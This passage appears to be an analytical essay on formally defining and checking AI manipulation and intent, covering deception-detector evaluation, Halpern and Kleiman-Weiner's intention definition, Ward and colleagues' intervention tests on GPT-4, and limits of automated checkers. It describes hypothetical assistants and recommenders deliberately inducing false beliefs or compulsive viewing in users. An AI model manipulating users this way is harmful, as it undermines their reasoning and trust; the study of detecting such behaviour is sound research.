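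Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find a similar problem in research on lie detectors for AI. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But labelling an example as strategic deception requires claims about the system's beliefs and goals, and for current language models there may be no definite answer. They give the comparison of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. Watching how it behaves with a sceptical owner would give some evidence. Language models are harder to judge because a prompt can change what a model seems to believe, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere in its context.

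### A formal account of intent

The trickery and covert-influence accounts both depend on what the influencer intends. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a mathematical definition of intention that could supply part of what both accounts need.

Their agent has a set of causal models that it considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for every complete outcome. An agent intends an action if it performs it, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. To find out whether the agent intended to affect some outcome, we go through these steps:

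1. Fix that outcome at the value the chosen action would give it, whatever the agent does.
2. Check whether some alternative action is now at least as good for the agent.
3. If so, and if no smaller set of fixed outcomes has the same result, the agent intended to affect that outcome.

The idea is that once an agent is guaranteed what it wanted from an action, it no longer needs the action. When one outcome is only part of the agent's reason, the definition lets us fix several together. The last step keeps side effects from counting as intended just because we fixed them along with an outcome that mattered.

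An invented version of the exercise case shows how this works. The assistant scores 10 points if the user exercises and loses 1 for using an argument it rates as weak. In its causal model, the argument makes her overrate the link between exercise and earnings, and this gets her to exercise. Using the argument therefore scores 9, and staying silent scores 0. If she were going to overrate the link whatever the assistant did, silence would score 10 and the argument would still score 9. The assistant would therefore stay silent, which shows that it intended to make her overrate the link.

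Suppose instead that, in the assistant's model, the argument gets the user to the gym by reminding her of it, and her overrating the link is a side effect. If she would overrate the link anyway and the assistant stayed silent, she would get no reminder and wouldn't go, and the assistant would score 0. So the assistant didn't intend her to overrate the link. The words, the user's reaction and the assistant's score are the same under both models.

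So the definition gives a clear answer only after someone has supplied the agent's causal model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. In one of their examples, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. If the model uses separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intended his death. In the exercise case, the answer could likewise depend on whether the modeller treats "the argument moves her" and "she overrates the argument" as one variable or two.

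Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. Calculating what an agent intended can be very hard when many outcomes matter to the agent, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to be manageable in practice, where only a few outcomes matter.

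Even an agreed measure of intent would not show whether the assistant regards the resulting state as faulty, which matters under the trickery account. It would not help with the norm-deviation account at all.

### Testing intent by changing the situation

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's (2018) definition of intending a particular result. An agent may count as intending a result it can't influence, and may not count as intending the result that was its actual reason for acting. Both faults appear in an example of a video recommender that wants a user to keep watching. The recommender's best outcome is that she falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends her to watch only when she happens to fall asleep, and not when its choice of video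 keeps her watching. Ward and colleagues' definition counts a result as intended only in the circumstances where, according to the agent's own model, the agent's decision causes it.

They also propose a test that doesn't require reading the agent's model. The tester guarantees a result and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. If the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting, but if the user had said "apple", it carried on. This is evidence that it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

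This test requires rerunning the conversation with something changed, so a single transcript isn't enough. A developer could tell the exercise assistant that the user has already joined a gym and see whether it drops the argument about earnings. The developer could instead tell it that the user already expects exercise to raise her pay a lot, to find out whether it was trying to create that faulty belief.

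But such changes can have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted it to what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. They prove that the test matches the agent's real intentions if the agent always makes the best choice however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The tester's causal model must also match the agent's. It is unclear how far these conditions hold for language models.

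Finding an intention in the recommender doesn't show that the intention is manipulative, either. The recommender can keep a user watching by showing the comedy she likes or something addictive. Both get the same score, and in both cases the intention is for her to watch.

Other researchers measure intention as a matter of degree. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) scores an agent by comparing what it does with the behaviour that would best achieve a given result. A score above an upper threshold is evidence that the agent intended the result, a score below a lower threshold is evidence that it didn't, and a score in between is evidence for neither. Applying this to the exercise assistant would require a model of how each possible message changes the user's chance of going to the gym. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that agreeing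 on a formal definition of intention is an open problem, and reports that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

### What a checker can still establish

A developer can check a condition that names one definition and states its model of the person. For house buyers, a condition based on the norm-deviation account might be:

> No message may move the modelled buyer's risk estimate more than 5 percentage points further from the estimate the survey supports.

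The rival bidder truthfully says that both the surveyor and the estate agent have mentioned the crack. This message fails if the modelled buyer counts these as two findings, but passes if the buyer knows that the agent was only repeating the survey. Each result is correct for the buyer modelled, so the developer would have to say which buyer the model represents and show that real buyers resemble that buyer.

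A message can meet the condition for both buyers and still be manipulative. The bidder could add a photograph of a collapsed house, which leaves the buyer's estimate at 20% but frightens her so much that she loses sleep. Under the trickery account, this is manipulation because the bidder is trying to cause a fear that the bidder considers excessive. The condition doesn't cover this because it measures only her estimate of the risk.

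Other conditions don't try to capture a definition of manipulation. The simplest is factual accuracy, which a checker can test by comparing an assistant's statements with reliable sources, without knowing what the assistant believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a more demanding version, which looks for statements that the system believes to be false. They think this version removes the need to establish a motive but leaves the problem of establishing what the system believes. The exercise argument passes both versions because it is true and the assistant knows it, but it is still manipulation under the trickery account.

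A checker can also test for disclosure if someone lists what the influencer must disclose. It could check whether a letter about a default states the default's usual effect and the reason for choosing it, but not whether anyone has read the letter. Under the covert-influence account, a fully disclosed influence would not be manipulative if the target read and understood the disclosure. But the colleague who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic has disclosed everything, and he still manipulates her under the trickery account because he tries to give her a desire that goes against her own judgment. If he succeeds, he also manipulates her under the norm-deviation account.

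Another checkable condition is that opting out must be as easy as opting in. It could require that leaving a service take no more steps than joining it, and a program could count the clicks. This would catch what designers call a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join but tiring to cancel. Klenk uses the roach motel as an example of manipulation that its victims are often fully aware of, so a checker that looked only for hidden influence would miss it. But even if staff can leave or rejoin a pension scheme by ticking one box, the employer who hopes they will mistake 6% for advice is still manipulating them under the trickery account.

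These conditions can also all hold at once. The letter that Ines received was accurate and gave the employer's reason for choosing 6%. If it also had one box to tick for leaving and another for rejoining, it would pass all three checks. She still stayed in the scheme without considering how much to save, which is enough for manipulation under the bypassing-reason account.
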